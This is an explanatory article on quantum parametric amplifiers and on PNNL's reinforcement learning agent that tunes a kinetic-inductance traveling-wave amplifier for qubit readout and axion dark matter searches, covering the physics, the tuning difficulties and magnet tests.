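# The PNNL AI agent that tunes quantum parametric amplifiers

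## What is a quantum parametric amplifier, and who needs one?

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, have trained a program to set the controls of a quantum parametric amplifier. The amplifier is a superconducting device that strengthens very weak microwave signals while adding little more noise than quantum mechanics requires. The program is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning it learned by trial and error to choose settings that earn a high numerical reward. Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* that the agent controlled an amplifier in real time.

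In *Exploring AI/ML tools for axion dark matter detection*, the PNNL physicist Boutan (2025) calls these amplifiers critical for quantum computing and for precision physics experiments, including the search for dark matter. In both fields, the signal starts out inside a refrigerator at a fraction of a degree above absolute zero and is far too weak for ordinary electronics to record.

### Two very weak signals

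A qubit is the quantum computer's counterpart of a bit. In superconducting machines, it is a small circuit that uses two of its energy levels to represent 0 and 1. Engineers measure it indirectly by coupling it to a microwave resonator, a second circuit that responds strongly at one frequency. The qubit's state shifts that frequency slightly up or down. In the usual procedure, called dispersive readout, the electronics send a probe tone to the resonator, and the phase of the tone that comes out shows which way the frequency moved (Wong, 2026, *Review of Superconducting Qubit Devices and Their Large-Scale Integration*). Lio (2026), in *Qubit-Based Benchmarking of InP HEMT LNAs*, measured a device whose resonator sits at 5.938 GHz. The qubit shifts that frequency by 0.043 MHz in either direction, less than one part in 100,000.

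The outgoing tone typically carries about −120 dBm (120 decibels below one milliwatt, or 10⁻¹⁵ W), which at 6 GHz is about 250 photons per microsecond. Experimenters can't make up for the weak signal by turning up the probe, because a strong tone disturbs the qubit. They also can't measure for a long time, because an excited qubit decays, after about 120 microseconds on average in Lio's device.

The dark matter signal is weaker by another nine orders of magnitude. Axions are hypothetical light particles that may make up dark matter, and a haloscope searches for them with a cold, tunable microwave cavity inside a strong magnet. In the magnetic field, an axion can convert into a photon whose frequency depends on the axion's mass, and the cavity enhances the conversion when its resonance matches that frequency. Nobody knows the mass, so the experimenters move a rod inside the cavity to shift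 the resonance in small steps and look for a signal at each one. In PNNL's *Hunting for Dark Matter Axions* (2024), Boutan likens this to turning a radio dial in search of a faint station. The Axion Dark Matter eXperiment (ADMX), a collaboration to which PNNL belongs, runs a haloscope at the University of Washington. UCLA Dark Matter 2025's *The Axion Dark Matter eXperiment (ADMX)* (2025), a conference abstract, puts the cavity's volume at about 100 litres, the magnetic field at about 8 tesla and the cavity's quality factor at about 40,000. At 1 GHz, for example, that quality factor means a resonance only 25 kHz wide. Even with this cavity and magnet, Boutan expects a signal below 10⁻²⁴ W, which at 1 GHz is no more than one or two photons per second.

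Noise makes such signals hard to record. Every amplifier adds noise, and engineers express the amount as a noise temperature, the temperature of a source that would emit the same noise. The noise power is k × T × B, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the noise temperature and B the width of the frequency band. *Multi-stage Quantum Amplifier Readout Chain* (Howe, Giachero and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about 300 K for a room-temperature semiconductor amplifier. For example, at 300 K the noise power in a band 1 MHz wide is 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ W, four times the qubit signal. In a 1 kHz band it is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ W, four million times the axion signal. Averaging can recover a steady signal that is weaker than the noise, but it takes longer when there is more noise.

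The first amplifier has to be much quieter than this. It also has to sit close to the source, because cables and connectors absorb part of the signal on its way up, and anything warm emits microwaves of its own. Physicists often count such noise in photons, or quanta, by dividing the noise power per hertz by the energy of one photon. At 5 GHz, a component at 4 K emits about 16 quanta of thermal noise, while one at 20 mK emits almost none.

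A qubit readout chain arranges its amplifiers from coldest to warmest. *Benchmarking the quality of multiplexed qubit readout beyond assignment fidelity* (2025) describes a chain in which the signal passes from the resonator to a parametric amplifier on the coldest stage of the refrigerator. It then goes through two low-noise high-electron-mobility transistor (HEMT) amplifiers, through mixers, and into a digitizer that yields a 0 or a 1. *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems* (2026) gives typical gains of about 20 dB from the parametric amplifier and at least another 40 dB after it. Gain is output power divided by input power, and 20 dB is a factor of 100, so the 10⁻¹⁵ W signal becomes 10⁻¹³ W and then 10⁻⁹ W, which room-temperature electronics can handle. ADMX uses the same order. Rybka traces its signal from the cavity to a parametric amplifier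 and then to a transistor amplifier, with circulators (components that route microwaves in one direction only) before and after the parametric amplifier.

### Pump, signal and idler

A parametric amplifier strengthens a weak signal by transferring energy to it from a strong microwave tone, called the pump, whereas a transistor amplifier draws its energy from a steady supply current. This transfer requires a nonlinear medium, because in an ordinary cable the two waves would pass through each other unchanged.

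In the type of amplifier that PNNL's agent tunes, the nonlinear medium is a thin superconducting film. Paired electrons carry the current in it, and because the pairs have inertia, the current resists change much as it would in a coil. This is kinetic inductance, and it rises with the current I. Howe, Giachero and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetic Inductance Traveling Wave Parametric Amplifiers Near the Quantum Limit*, write it as

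L = L_0 [1 + (I/I_scale)² + …],

where L_0 is the inductance at zero current and I_scale is a constant of the film. Now let I be the sum of a steady bias current I_dc and an oscillating pump current I_p. The square then contains the term 2·I_dc·I_p, which makes the inductance oscillate at the pump frequency, and the term I_p², which makes it oscillate at twice the pump frequency.

With the first of these terms, amplification goes as follows:

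1. The signal, at frequency f_s, mixes with the pump, at f_p, and produces a new wave at the difference frequency f_i = f_p − f_s. This wave is the idler.
2. The idler mixes with the pump in its turn and produces a wave at f_p − f_i, which is f_s again.
3. That wave adds to the signal. A stronger signal produces more idler, and both grow at the pump's expense.

A pump photon splits into a signal photon and an idler photon. Energy conservation requires f_p = f_s + f_i, and the process is called three-wave mixing because it involves three photons. In *Demonstration of a Quantum Noise Limited Traveling-Wave Parametric Amplifier* (Klimovich, Day and colleagues, 2023), the pump ran at 11.297 GHz, so a 5 GHz signal had an idler at 6.297 GHz.

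Without a bias current, the term 2·I_dc·I_p vanishes and I_p² remains. Two pump photons then turn into a signal photon and an idler photon, with 2f_p = f_s + f_i, which is called four-wave mixing. For example, a 6 GHz pump gives a 5 GHz signal an idler at 7 GHz. The pump lies in the middle of the amplified band, so it is hard to filter out before it overloads the next amplifier. In three-wave mixing, the pump frequency is far above the signal frequencies.

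The wave from step 2 strengthens the signal only if the two stay in step, and a long line has to be designed to keep them so. The line of Klimovich and colleagues is 86 mm long and carries waves at 0.8% of the speed of light, so a 5 GHz wave goes through about 180 cycles between input and output. Over that many cycles, a slight mismatch among the three waves can build up until the new contribution weakens the signal. The condition for staying in step, called phase matching, is to a first approximation k_p = k_s + k_i, where the terms are the wavenumbers of the pump, signal and idler, and a wavenumber is the phase a wave gains per unit of length. This condition needs a correction because the pump raises the line's inductance, which changes the wavenumbers of the signal and idler by twice the proportion that it changes the pump's own. Designers compensate by varying the shape of the line periodically,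 which creates a band gap, a narrow range of frequencies that the line does not transmit. Near the gap, the relation between frequency and wavenumber stops being a straight line, so a pump frequency at the right distance from the gap restores the match.

If the match is perfect, Howe and colleagues find that the gain is G = cosh²(gx), where x is the length of the line and g is a growth rate that depends on the bias current, the pump current and the frequencies. The hyperbolic cosine soon approaches an exponential, so gain rises steeply with length. A gain of 20 dB requires gx of about 3, and half that length would give only 7 dB. Reflections at the ends of the line limit how much gain a longer line can provide. Klimovich and colleagues explain that once the gain exceeds the losses of a round trip, the device starts to oscillate on its own.

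### Resonant and traveling-wave amplifiers

There are two ways to give the waves enough time in the nonlinear medium. The Josephson parametric amplifier (JPA) keeps them in a resonator. Its nonlinear element is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by an insulator so thin that electron pairs tunnel through it. The resonator limits the amplifier's bandwidth, which Howe and colleagues put at 100 MHz or less, and raising the gain narrows it further. The resonant amplifier in *High-frequency dispersive readout of a superconducting qubit* (2025) has a wider band than that, 250 MHz at 20 dB of gain, and adds 0.61 photons of noise. For the qubit measurement, the experimenters ran it at 26 dB, where the band was narrower but still wider than the bandwidth of their readout pulses.

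A narrow band is not much of a problem in a haloscope, because the cavity responds to a far narrower one, but the amplifier has to be retuned as the cavity's frequency changes. ADMX, for example, is a haloscope that uses a JPA. Quantum computers need a wider band because engineers like to read several qubits over one line, each at its own frequency, and the amplifier has to cover them all.

The traveling-wave parametric amplifier (TWPA) has no resonator. The waves pass once through a long nonlinear line, and the bandwidth widens to a few gigahertz. In a Josephson TWPA, the line consists of thousands of junctions in series. These are hard to fabricate, sensitive to magnetic fields, and easy to overload. *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems* gives the typical saturation power of a TWPA in qubit readout as around −100 dBm at the input, and cites recent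 reports of up to −84 dBm. At −120 dBm per qubit, a hundred readout tones have a combined power of −100 dBm, and an amplifier begins to distort before it saturates fully.

PNNL's agent tunes the kinetic inductance traveling-wave parametric amplifier (KI-TWPA), which replaces the junctions with the single film described above. The devices of Howe and colleagues reached gains above 25 dB and bandwidths beyond 3 GHz, with a system noise of 1.1 quanta, and handled about a thousand times more power than comparable Josephson devices. They needed no magnetic shielding, which is of interest for an experiment built around a magnet, such as ADMX. The layout that ADMX (2024) presented includes a separate field-free region along with its quantum amplifier package. However, the tests in tesla-scale fields that Howe and colleagues cite used resonant kinetic inductance amplifiers, not traveling-wave ones.

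The KI-TWPA's main drawback is that it needs a lot of pump power. The film becomes appreciably nonlinear only when the current approaches I_scale, and older devices needed pumps up to ten orders of magnitude stronger than the signals in a qubit measurement. That much power heats components and worsens the noise performance. Thinner films have since cut the required power by about a factor of ten.

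### The quantum limit, and the rest of the chain

The idler also accounts for the noise that even a perfect parametric amplifier adds. An empty microwave line at absolute zero still carries vacuum fluctuations, worth half a photon. The amplifier receives such fluctuations at the signal frequency and at the idler frequency, and its output at the signal frequency contains both. The part from the idler comes through with a gain of G − 1. To compare it with the incoming signal one divides by G, and the added noise is then

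A = ½ (1 − 1/G)

photons. With no gain (G = 1) this is zero. At 20 dB it is 0.495, practically half a photon. The same bound holds for every amplifier that preserves phase, meaning one that strengthens the whole wave without favouring one part of its cycle, and physicists call an amplifier quantum-noise-limited when it comes close to the bound.

Half a photon of noise corresponds to a noise temperature of hf/2k, where h is Planck's constant, f is the frequency and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 5 GHz, half a photon is 0.12 K and a whole photon is 0.24 K. (Howe and colleagues (2026) equate half a quantum at 5 GHz with 0.24 K, but their conversion of 300 K into about 1,250 quanta implies 0.24 K for a whole one.) The limit rises in proportion to frequency, which is one reason axion searches get harder at higher frequencies.

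Real devices do reach this limit. Klimovich and colleagues measured the added noise of a KI-TWPA with about 20 dB of gain at 20 mK. The noise followed the formula across the band, from near zero where the amplifier had no gain to about half a photon where the gain was high. The shape of that curve is stronger evidence than its height, because slow drifts in the apparatus could move the whole curve up or down by around 0.2 photons, depending on the reference measurement. They also demonstrated the one exception to the limit, which occurs at exactly half the pump frequency. There the signal and idler coincide, and the amplifier strengthens one phase component of the wave while it weakens the other. An ideal amplifier in this mode need not add noise to the component it strengthens.

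The noise of the later amplifiers still counts, but less. For a chain of amplifiers the total, as it would appear at the input, is

T_sys = T_1 + T_2/G_1,

where T_1 and G_1 are the noise temperature and gain of the first amplifier and T_2 is the noise temperature of the second. A third stage adds T_3/(G_1·G_2), and so on. Each stage's noise shrinks by the gain of everything in front of it, so the first amplifier largely decides how quiet the whole receiver is.

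Without a parametric amplifier, the HEMT is the first amplifier, and nothing reduces the effect of its noise. Lio tested four HEMT amplifiers in this position, with noise temperatures of 1.1 to 1.5 K. A 3-microsecond measurement with them identified the qubit's state correctly in 82 to 87% of cases. A qubit can be read without a parametric amplifier, though. Lio cites an experiment that reached 99.5% in 140 nanoseconds with a HEMT alone, using a technique that protects the qubit from decay during readout, although according to its own report a better amplifier would improve the result. Haloscope experimenters have fewer options because they cannot shape or strengthen the signal they are looking for. Boutan is working on an alternative that replaces amplification with a qubit that counts single photons.

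If a quantum-limited parametric amplifier with T_1 = 0.12 K precedes a HEMT with a noise temperature of, say, 2 K, then 20 dB of gain in the first amplifier reduces the HEMT's contribution to 2 K/100 = 0.02 K, and the chain's total noise temperature is 0.14 K. A room-temperature amplifier with a noise temperature of 300 K adds only 0.0003 K if the HEMT provides another 40 dB of gain. With only 10 dB of gain in the first amplifier, the HEMT contributes 2 K/10 = 0.2 K, more than the parametric amplifier itself, and the total rises to 0.32 K. The receiver's noise therefore more than doubles, even if the parametric amplifier still operates at the quantum limit. Loss between the parametric amplifier and the HEMT has the same effect as missing gain, so a cable that absorbs half the power doubles the HEMT's contribution.

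## Why is such an amplifier hard to tune?

Boutan describes quantum-noise-limited amplifiers as notoriously difficult to tune up. The operator of a KI-TWPA chooses an operating point, which is a combination of bias current, pump frequency and pump power. The best value of each depends on the other two, and the highest gain tends to lie close to where the film stops superconducting. Changes in temperature and magnetic field can shift the best operating point after the operator has found it.

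### Bias current and pump power

Three-wave mixing needs both a bias current and a pump current, and the pump current grows with the square root of the pump power. For a perfectly phase-matched line and a signal at half the pump frequency, Howe and colleagues write out the gain formula G = cosh²(gx) in terms of the controls:

G = cosh²[¼ · I_dc·I_p / (I_scale² + I_dc²) · k_p·x].

The bias current I_dc and the constant I_scale are those of the inductance formula, I_p now stands for the amplitude of the pump current, and x is the length of the line. The pump's wavenumber k_p is 2πf_p·√(L_d·C), where f_p is the pump frequency, L_d the line's inductance per unit length with the bias on, and C its capacitance per unit length. (The article prints k_s = k_i = k_p at this step, but the result follows from k_s = k_i = k_p/2.)

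The gain is sensitive to small changes in current. Cutting the pump power by less than 1 dB is enough to lower the expression in the square brackets by 10% from 3, the value that gives 20 dB of gain. The gain then drops to about 17.5 dB, and the next amplifier's contribution to the receiver's noise almost doubles.

Many pairs of bias and pump currents give the same gain. For example, as long as the bias current is small compared with I_scale, 25% more bias allows 20% less pump current, or 36% less pump power. In *A three-wave mixing kinetic inductance traveling-wave amplifier with near-quantum-limited noise performance*, Malnou, Vissers and colleagues (2020) found that with more bias, their amplifier needed less pump power but saturated at weaker signals. With less bias and a stronger pump, it handled strong signals better, until the line lost its superconductivity and limited the gain, which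 they suspected was due to weak spots in the line.

The bias current must stay below the critical current, or the film stops superconducting. In the devices of Howe and colleagues, the critical current is only about a third of I_scale. The pump power also has a practical limit, because a strong pump warms the refrigerator. In *Magnetic-Field and Temperature Limits of a Kinetic-Inductance Traveling-Wave Parametric Amplifier*, Janssen, Faramarzi and colleagues (2025) capped the pump power at 17 dBm at the source to keep the coldest stage below 50 mK.

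### Pump frequency

The pump frequency largely determines which signals the line amplifies well. The pump runs close to the band gap, so a small change in its frequency strongly affects phase matching. Malnou and colleagues' amplifier had a gap at 8.5 GHz. With the pump at 8.895 GHz, the gain was fairly flat and averaged 16.5 dB between 3.5 and 5.5 GHz. When they raised the pump frequency by 36 MHz, or 0.4%, the gain dipped in the middle of the band.

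Their calculations explain the sag. At the higher pump frequency, the signal and idler frequencies that match perfectly are far apart, and the frequencies between them match poorly. Lowering the pump frequency brings the pair closer together and flattens the gain curve, until the two meet at half the pump frequency. If the pump frequency drops further, no pair matches, and the gain falls everywhere. The amplifier therefore has its widest, flattest gain at a pump frequency just above those at which it works badly.

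The bias current shifts this whole pattern because it raises the inductance to L_d = L_0(1 + I_dc²/I_scale²). One simulation by Howe and colleagues uses a bias of 220 µA and an I_scale of 2 mA. These values raise the inductance by 1.2%, slow the waves by 0.6%, and lower a band gap near 12 GHz by about 70 MHz. That shift is twice the step that reshaped Malnou and colleagues' gain curve, so anyone who changes the bias current has to find the pump frequency again. Pump power also matters, because the correction to the phase-matching condition is proportional to it.

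The bias also changes the line's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling wave. Microwave cables have an impedance of 50 ohms, and a line with a different impedance reflects part of the wave. Howe and colleagues give most of their line an impedance of 48 ohms, so that the bias raises it to about 50. Near the critical current, however, the impedance can rise by up to 30%.

### What the formula leaves out

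Malnou and colleagues use an equivalent formula. For a line of 66,000 cells with their typical figures, it gives about 22 dB, but they measured 16.5 dB. Imperfect phase matching across the band probably explains some of the difference, but real lines also depart from the formula in other ways.

One is ripple. Waves reflect at both ends of the line, and the reflections alternately strengthen and weaken the signal as its frequency changes. Malnou and colleagues saw ripples of about 1 dB every 8 MHz, a spacing that fits a round trip through their 33 cm line. Howe and colleagues estimate the height of the ripple, from peak to trough, as

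δG = 10·log₁₀[(1 + GηΓ²)/(1 − GηΓ²)] decibels,

where η is the fraction of power that the line transmits without the pump and Γ is the fraction of the wave's amplitude that each end reflects. As an illustration, take a lossless line with Γ = 0.05. At 20 dB of gain the ripple is 2.2 dB, at 23 dB it is 4.8 dB, and at 26 dB the formula diverges. An operator who raises the gain therefore makes it less even.

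The line also absorbs part of the signal. The quickest way to measure gain is to compare the output with the pump on and off, but this on/off gain leaves out the loss, which is present both times. In one of Howe and colleagues' amplifiers, the on/off gain was flattest with the pump at 14.65 GHz, but the true gain, with the loss subtracted, was flattest at 14.70 GHz. Tuning to 14.70 GHz widened the amplifier's low-noise band from 3.1 GHz to 3.4 GHz.

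The formula holds only for weak signals. The amplifier of Malnou and colleagues lost 1 dB of gain at an input power of −63 dBm, about 7 dB below the power their theory predicted. The formula also includes only the pump, signal and idler, while a real line produces further waves, such as harmonics of the pump. These extra waves take energy from the pump and add noise. Howe and colleagues found that a model with only three waves often fails to reproduce the line's behavior, and they extended their simulation software to include more.

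Finally, too much current breaks down the device's superconductivity in a runaway process, and the gain disappears. The formula omits this limit, so its predicted gain keeps rising with current. For one gain curve, Howe and colleagues raised the pump power to just below the onset of what they call uncontrolled nonlinearities.

The combined effect can be very irregular. Janssen and colleagues used a KI-TWPA with four-wave mixing that needs no bias current, which leaves only two controls, pump power and pump frequency. They measured how much the amplifier improved the signal-to-noise ratio at many settings of both, and describe the result as a "chaotic landscape" with no clear best range of pump power. Under a strong pump, the device also switched states on rare occasions between a gain measurement and the noise measurement that followed, so a single reading at an operating point can mislead.

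### Drift with temperature and magnetic field

In stable surroundings, a KI-TWPA can hold its gain well. Malnou and colleagues' amplifier kept a steady gain through a noise measurement of about 12 hours. Moderate warming also has little effect on the gain. Janssen and colleagues adjusted the pump at each temperature and got similar gain up to 4 K, although the best pump power began to rise at around 3 K, where the line absorbs more. The noise worsened at much lower temperatures, which an operator watching only the gain would miss. The amplifier improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 3 dB up to 1.2 K, but the improvement disappeared by around 3 K because warm components send thermal photons into both the signal and the idler.

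Magnetic fields harm the amplifier's performance more. A field can enter a superconducting film as vortices, tiny whirlpools of current that each carry one quantum of magnetic flux. The microwave current pushes them back and forth, and their motion absorbs power. The field also raises the kinetic inductance, which disturbs phase matching.

Vortices can stay in the film after the field is removed, so the same settings in the same field can give different results depending on the amplifier's history. When Janssen and colleagues raised a field perpendicular to their chip, the gain held until about 60 mT and then fell steeply. When they lowered the field again, the gain returned only after the field had reached about 10 mT in the opposite direction. The original improvement in signal-to-noise ratio did not return in later sweeps. Boutan adds that amplifiers often behave differently after every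 cooldown.

### Tests in a strong magnet

PNNL and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which made the amplifiers, tested two KI-TWPAs inside a strong magnet without shielding (Boutan, Lentz and colleagues, 2026, *Operation of Unshielded Kinetic-Inductance Traveling-Wave Parametric Amplifiers in Multi-Tesla Fields*). They mounted one chip perpendicular to the field and the other parallel to it, and measured on/off gain as they varied the field and all three controls.

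| | Perpendicular chip | Parallel chip |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 0–35 mT | 0–1.5 T |
| Bias current | 120–320 µA | 260–350 µA |
| Pump frequency | 12.5–13.5 GHz | 13.9–14.6 GHz |
| Pump power | 21–23 dBm | 21–23 dBm |

The perpendicular chip kept its gain up to 5 or 10 mT. By 20 mT almost no combination of settings produced gain, and the line no longer transmitted microwaves even with the pump off. Vortices are the likely cause. Janssen and colleagues calculate that vortices become stable in the middle of their 0.34 µm wide line at 43 mT. The same formula gives about 6 mT for the 1 µm wide line on the PNNL chips, close to where the gain began to fall.

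The safe range of bias current shrank as well. The critical current of the perpendicular chip fell from 400 µA without a field to 260 µA at 20 mT. A bias of 300 µA, which is safe without a field, would stop the film from superconducting at 20 mT.

The parallel chip did far better, reaching more than 20 dB of gain and still giving about 10 dB at 1 T. Its gain was highest at 0.25 to 0.5 T (the article's conclusion misprints tesla as millitesla). But the result depends on good alignment. If the chip is tilted by one degree, a 1 T field has a perpendicular component of 17 mT, which was nearly enough to stop the other chip from amplifying. Boutan and colleagues aligned the chips by mechanical assembly alone and had no sensors to check the angle.

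The parallel chip needed a higher pump frequency to keep its gain in a magnetic field. The best value was 14.2 GHz without a field and about 400 MHz higher at 0.5 T. The increase is only a rough figure, because Boutan and colleagues tried nothing above 14.6 GHz and the best setting may be higher. They attribute the shift to a rise in kinetic inductance, which they estimate at no more than 8%. The size of the shift is plausible, but its direction is puzzling, because a higher inductance slows the waves and lowers the frequency of the band gap, which by itself would call for a lower pump frequency.

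The data also show that good settings lie close to breakdown. At some operating points, two of the three pump powers gave gain, while the third gave a loss because the film had stopped superconducting. The three powers were within 2 dB of one another.

The results are encouraging for an experiment built around a magnet, especially since the amplifiers still worked after several exposures to fields of up to 2.5 T, without being warmed up to drive out trapped flux. But the tests measured gain, not noise. When Janssen and colleagues applied perpendicular fields, the signal-to-noise ratio degraded before the gain did. Boutan and colleagues have begun a follow-up study that will measure noise in a mock axion search.

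### How a JPA's controls differ

A JPA also has three controls, but they act on a resonator. The resonator's inductance comes from SQUIDs, small superconducting loops that each contain two Josephson junctions. One control is the current in a coil, which sends magnetic flux through the loops. The flux changes the inductance and so sets the resonant frequency. The other two controls are again the frequency and power of the pump.

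The amplifier in HAYSTAC, a haloscope at Yale University, is sensitive to small changes in these controls. *Design and Operational Experience of a Microwave Cavity Axion Detector* (Al Kenany et al., 2016) reports that half a quantum of flux through each loop moves the resonance across its full 2 GHz range, while the amplified band is only 2.3 MHz wide at a gain of 21 dB. To keep the gain high, the team had to control the flux bias to 2 parts in 100,000 and the pump power to 0.01 dB. The formula above implies that a 0.01 dB error in pump power changes the gain of a 20 dB KI-TWPA by only 0.03 dB.

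A JPA's settings, however, follow a simpler pattern. The HAYSTAC software holds the pump frequency fixed and adjusts the flux until the gain peaks. If the peak is too low, it raises the pump power and adjusts the flux again. This procedure typically takes about 6 seconds and finds the lowest pump power that gives the desired gain, where the JPA is most stable. If the pump is too strong, the JPA oscillates or jumps between two or more stable states. CAPP, a South Korean axion programme, uses a similar procedure. *Josephson Parametric Amplifier based Quantum Noise Limited Amplifier Development for Axion Search* (2024) justifies this procedure with the observation that the lowest pump power also gives the lowest noise.

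How much the controls interfere with one another depends on the type of JPA. In the current-pumped JPAs that ADMX used in earlier runs, a stronger pump shifts the resonance, so the operator has to correct the flux, adjust the pump power again, and so on. *Design of a Resonator Array Axion Haloscope and its Projected Sensitivity* (Dyson, Awida and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to use flux-pumped JPAs, in which the pump acts through the magnetic flux at twice the signal frequency. The pump power does not shift the resonance in these devices, so the operator can set power and flux separately.

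JPAs drift as well. In an earlier ADMX run, temperature variations on the order of 300 to 400 mK were too large for stable gain. *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* (2020) describes a continuous search over pump powers and bias currents to compensate. In HAYSTAC, vibrations modulated the gain when the temperature fell below the operating point of 127 mK, apparently because a circulator's magnetic shielding worked less well. HAYSTAC also needed several layers of shielding around the JPA and a feedback circuit that wobbles the flux 26 times a second and uses the gain's response to correct the bias.

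A magnetic field can even be used to control a Josephson TWPA. Bazulin, Gandorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Field-induced phase-matching in Josephson traveling wave parametric amplifiers*, applied a field to a chain of 912 junction loops. With the pump at 12 GHz, three-wave gain appeared only above about six flux quanta per loop. The field was 22% weaker at the edges of the chip than in the middle. At high flux, this difference reversed the sign of the nonlinearity along parts of the chain, and these reversals kept the waves in step.

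The main practical difference between a JPA and a KI-TWPA is that the JPA needs tuning more often. A haloscope's JPA has to follow the cavity's frequency for months, and *First results from the HAYSTAC axion search* (2018) mentions no earlier application that had tuned a JPA continuously over a significant part of its range. A KI-TWPA can stay at one operating point while the cavity moves through many frequency steps. It needs a new operating point after a cooldown, or when the temperature or magnetic field changes.

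## What has PNNL built, and what has it shown?

PNNL has built a test bed for superconducting devices, recorded how KI-TWPAs respond to their controls, and trained an agent that has since tuned one of these amplifiers in real time. The only published evidence about the agent is a few slides from a May 2025 talk and two paragraphs in the white paper by Gonski and colleagues, and neither gives a figure for how fast or how well the agent tunes.

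### The test bed

The project grew out of the search for axions. Christian Boutan has worked on ADMX since 2011, and as a staff scientist he set out to give PNNL its own facility for quantum sensing at millikelvin temperatures. He operated superconducting qubits there in 2022, according to his staff biography (PNNL, *Christian Boutan*). In 2023 he became the first PNNL scientist to win an Early Career award from the Department of Energy's high energy physics programme. The award provides five years of funding (PNNL, 2023). In 2025 the department's QuantISED 2.0 programme gave him an award to study KI-TWPAs in strong magnetic fields.

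In the magnet tests by Boutan and colleagues, the amplifiers sat in the bore of a 9 T superconducting magnet. A gold-plated copper rod extended into the bore from the lowest stage of a dilution refrigerator, which cooled to about 10 mK. Three instruments were at room temperature: a current source that supplied the bias, a tone generator that set the frequency and power of the pump, and a vector network analyser that measured the gain. The analyser sent a weak tone through the amplifier, stepped it through a range of frequencies, and recorded the amplitude and phase of the output. A program that tunes an amplifier on this equipment therefore has to control the current source and the tone generator and read the analyser's measurements.

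The signal line contains 40 dB of attenuation to keep room-temperature noise away from the coldest stage. The pump line contains only 10 dB because the amplifier needs high pump power. During the measurements, the coldest stage warmed to as much as 90 mK, above the 50 mK that Janssen and colleagues allowed. Boutan and colleagues don't say how much of that heat came from the pump, but an agent that optimizes only gain would not take such heating into account.

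The measurements took five days in January 2025. The team spent the first day measuring critical currents, the next two exploring each chip's settings, and the last two recording gain over many combinations of bias current, pump frequency and pump power. The Department of Energy's high energy physics office paid for most of the work, partly through Boutan's Early Career award, and NIST and NASA contributed.

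### Why PNNL wants automatic controls

Tuning amplifiers is one part of a larger plan. In the abstract of his May 2025 talk, *Application to dark matter (axions)*, Boutan (2025) predicts that future axion searches will become too intricate to run by present methods. The difficulty comes from the size of the cavities, which must be smaller to resonate at higher frequencies. Doubling the frequency of a cavity of a given shape cuts its volume to an eighth. The signal shrinks with the volume, so experimenters plan to combine many small cavities. Engel, Boutan and Braine (2025), in *Identifying environmentally induced calibration changes in cryogenic RF axion detector systems*, point out that N cavities need N times as many measurements and must also stay in step with one another.

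Boutan's slides illustrate the operator's difficulty with a toy experiment that has one cavity, one circulator and one amplifier. The operator measures each part on the bench and builds a model of the whole. Once the experiment is in the refrigerator, the falling temperature and rising magnetic field change every part. The operator can no longer measure the parts one by one, and the readings from outside stop matching the model. Boutan proposes software that keeps the model up to date, chooses the measurements and adjusts the controls.

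PNNL's neural networks for reading the environment are part of this plan. Haloscope operators already use a network analyser to check the cavity's resonance. It measures scattering parameters, which compare the wave leaving each port of a circuit with the wave sent in, in both amplitude and phase. Operators need only the readings close to the resonance. Engel and colleagues asked whether the rest contain a "fingerprint" of the conditions inside the experiment.

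The circulator is a good place to look because its response changes with temperature and magnetic field. The researchers trained networks on readings labelled with the right answer, in three experiments that Gonski and colleagues describe:

| Circuit under measurement | What the network learned to identify |
|---|---|
| Two matching circuits with near-identical circulators | Which of the two circuits the readings came from |
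| A cavity, an antenna and a circulator, with a movable permanent magnet nearby | The position of the magnet |
| A circulator on the coldest plate of a dilution refrigerator | The temperatures of the refrigerator's stages |

All three supported the idea that the readings contain such information. In a related exercise, Boutan's group trained a network to infer the position of a cavity's tuning rod from a wide frequency sweep. The network did better when it received the phase as two separate components of the wave. The group next aimed to predict the cavity's resonant frequency directly, since an axion search requires that value.

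Engel and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, which seems right. The magnet experiment recovered a position, so an operator who wants a field in tesla still needs a calibration. If a network can tell two nearly identical circulators apart, as the first experiment suggests, a network trained on one may well misread the other. Each experiment might then need its own training data, labeled using ordinary sensors, and perhaps new data after any change of parts.

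A reliable fingerprint would help tune a KI-TWPA, especially where sensors are missing. But so far, Gonski and colleagues present the fingerprints and the amplifier agent as separate examples and do not report feeding one into the other.

### From recorded data to a live amplifier

Boutan introduced the agent on 20 May 2025 at a workshop on machine learning for detector electronics at the University of Hawai'i. His team consisted of S. Jones, C. DeSmet, T. Braine and J. Godinez, and the slide on the agent's training credits Jones.

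Boutan wanted the agent to do more than adjust three settings. The conventional procedure for tuning an amplifier uses several hardware configurations and several types of measurement, and he wanted the agent to decide which measurements to make and in what order. He thought it might find unexpected ways of running the amplifier. He also planned to simplify the hardware by moving to a radio-frequency system-on-chip, a single chip that can generate and digitize microwave signals.

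At the time of the talk, the agent was still training on recorded low-temperature data. It varied the bias current, pump power and pump frequency. Boutan named live operation as the next step. Recorded data can stand in for an amplifier if a program looks up the gain measured at each setting the agent picks. The agent can then practise without occupying a refrigerator. But it can only try recorded settings, and it won't encounter behaviour the recording missed, such as an amplifier changing state between measurements.

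The recordings may be from January 2025. The date roughly fits the slide's nickname for them, "Christmas Data!", and the January measurements varied the same three controls. However, Boutan and colleagues never mention the agent in their article on the magnet tests, so the connection is a guess.

The same slide reports more than 15 dB of wide-band, quantum-noise-limited gain in a 1 T field. This figure seems to describe the amplifier in the recorded data, and nothing on the slide indicates that the agent found the settings. The later article reports a lower gain at 1 T, roughly 10 dB. The two figures may be compatible, because the article's gain maps average over 4 to 10 GHz and several pump powers, which would hide higher gain at a single setting. The "quantum-noise-limited" claim is harder to support, since the article contains no noise measurements.

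The agent went into live operation sometime between the talk and the publication of the white paper. The white paper grew out of the Hawai'i workshop and appeared as a preprint in February 2026. The American Physical Society published it on 13 October 2026. It has more than a hundred authors and surveys machine learning hardware across particle physics, from collider triggers to neutrino telescopes. Its passage on the agent does not name a laboratory, but the type of amplifier and the three controls match those in Boutan's slides. Boutan, Tom Braine, Chance Desmet and Stephen Jones, all of PNNL, are among its authors.

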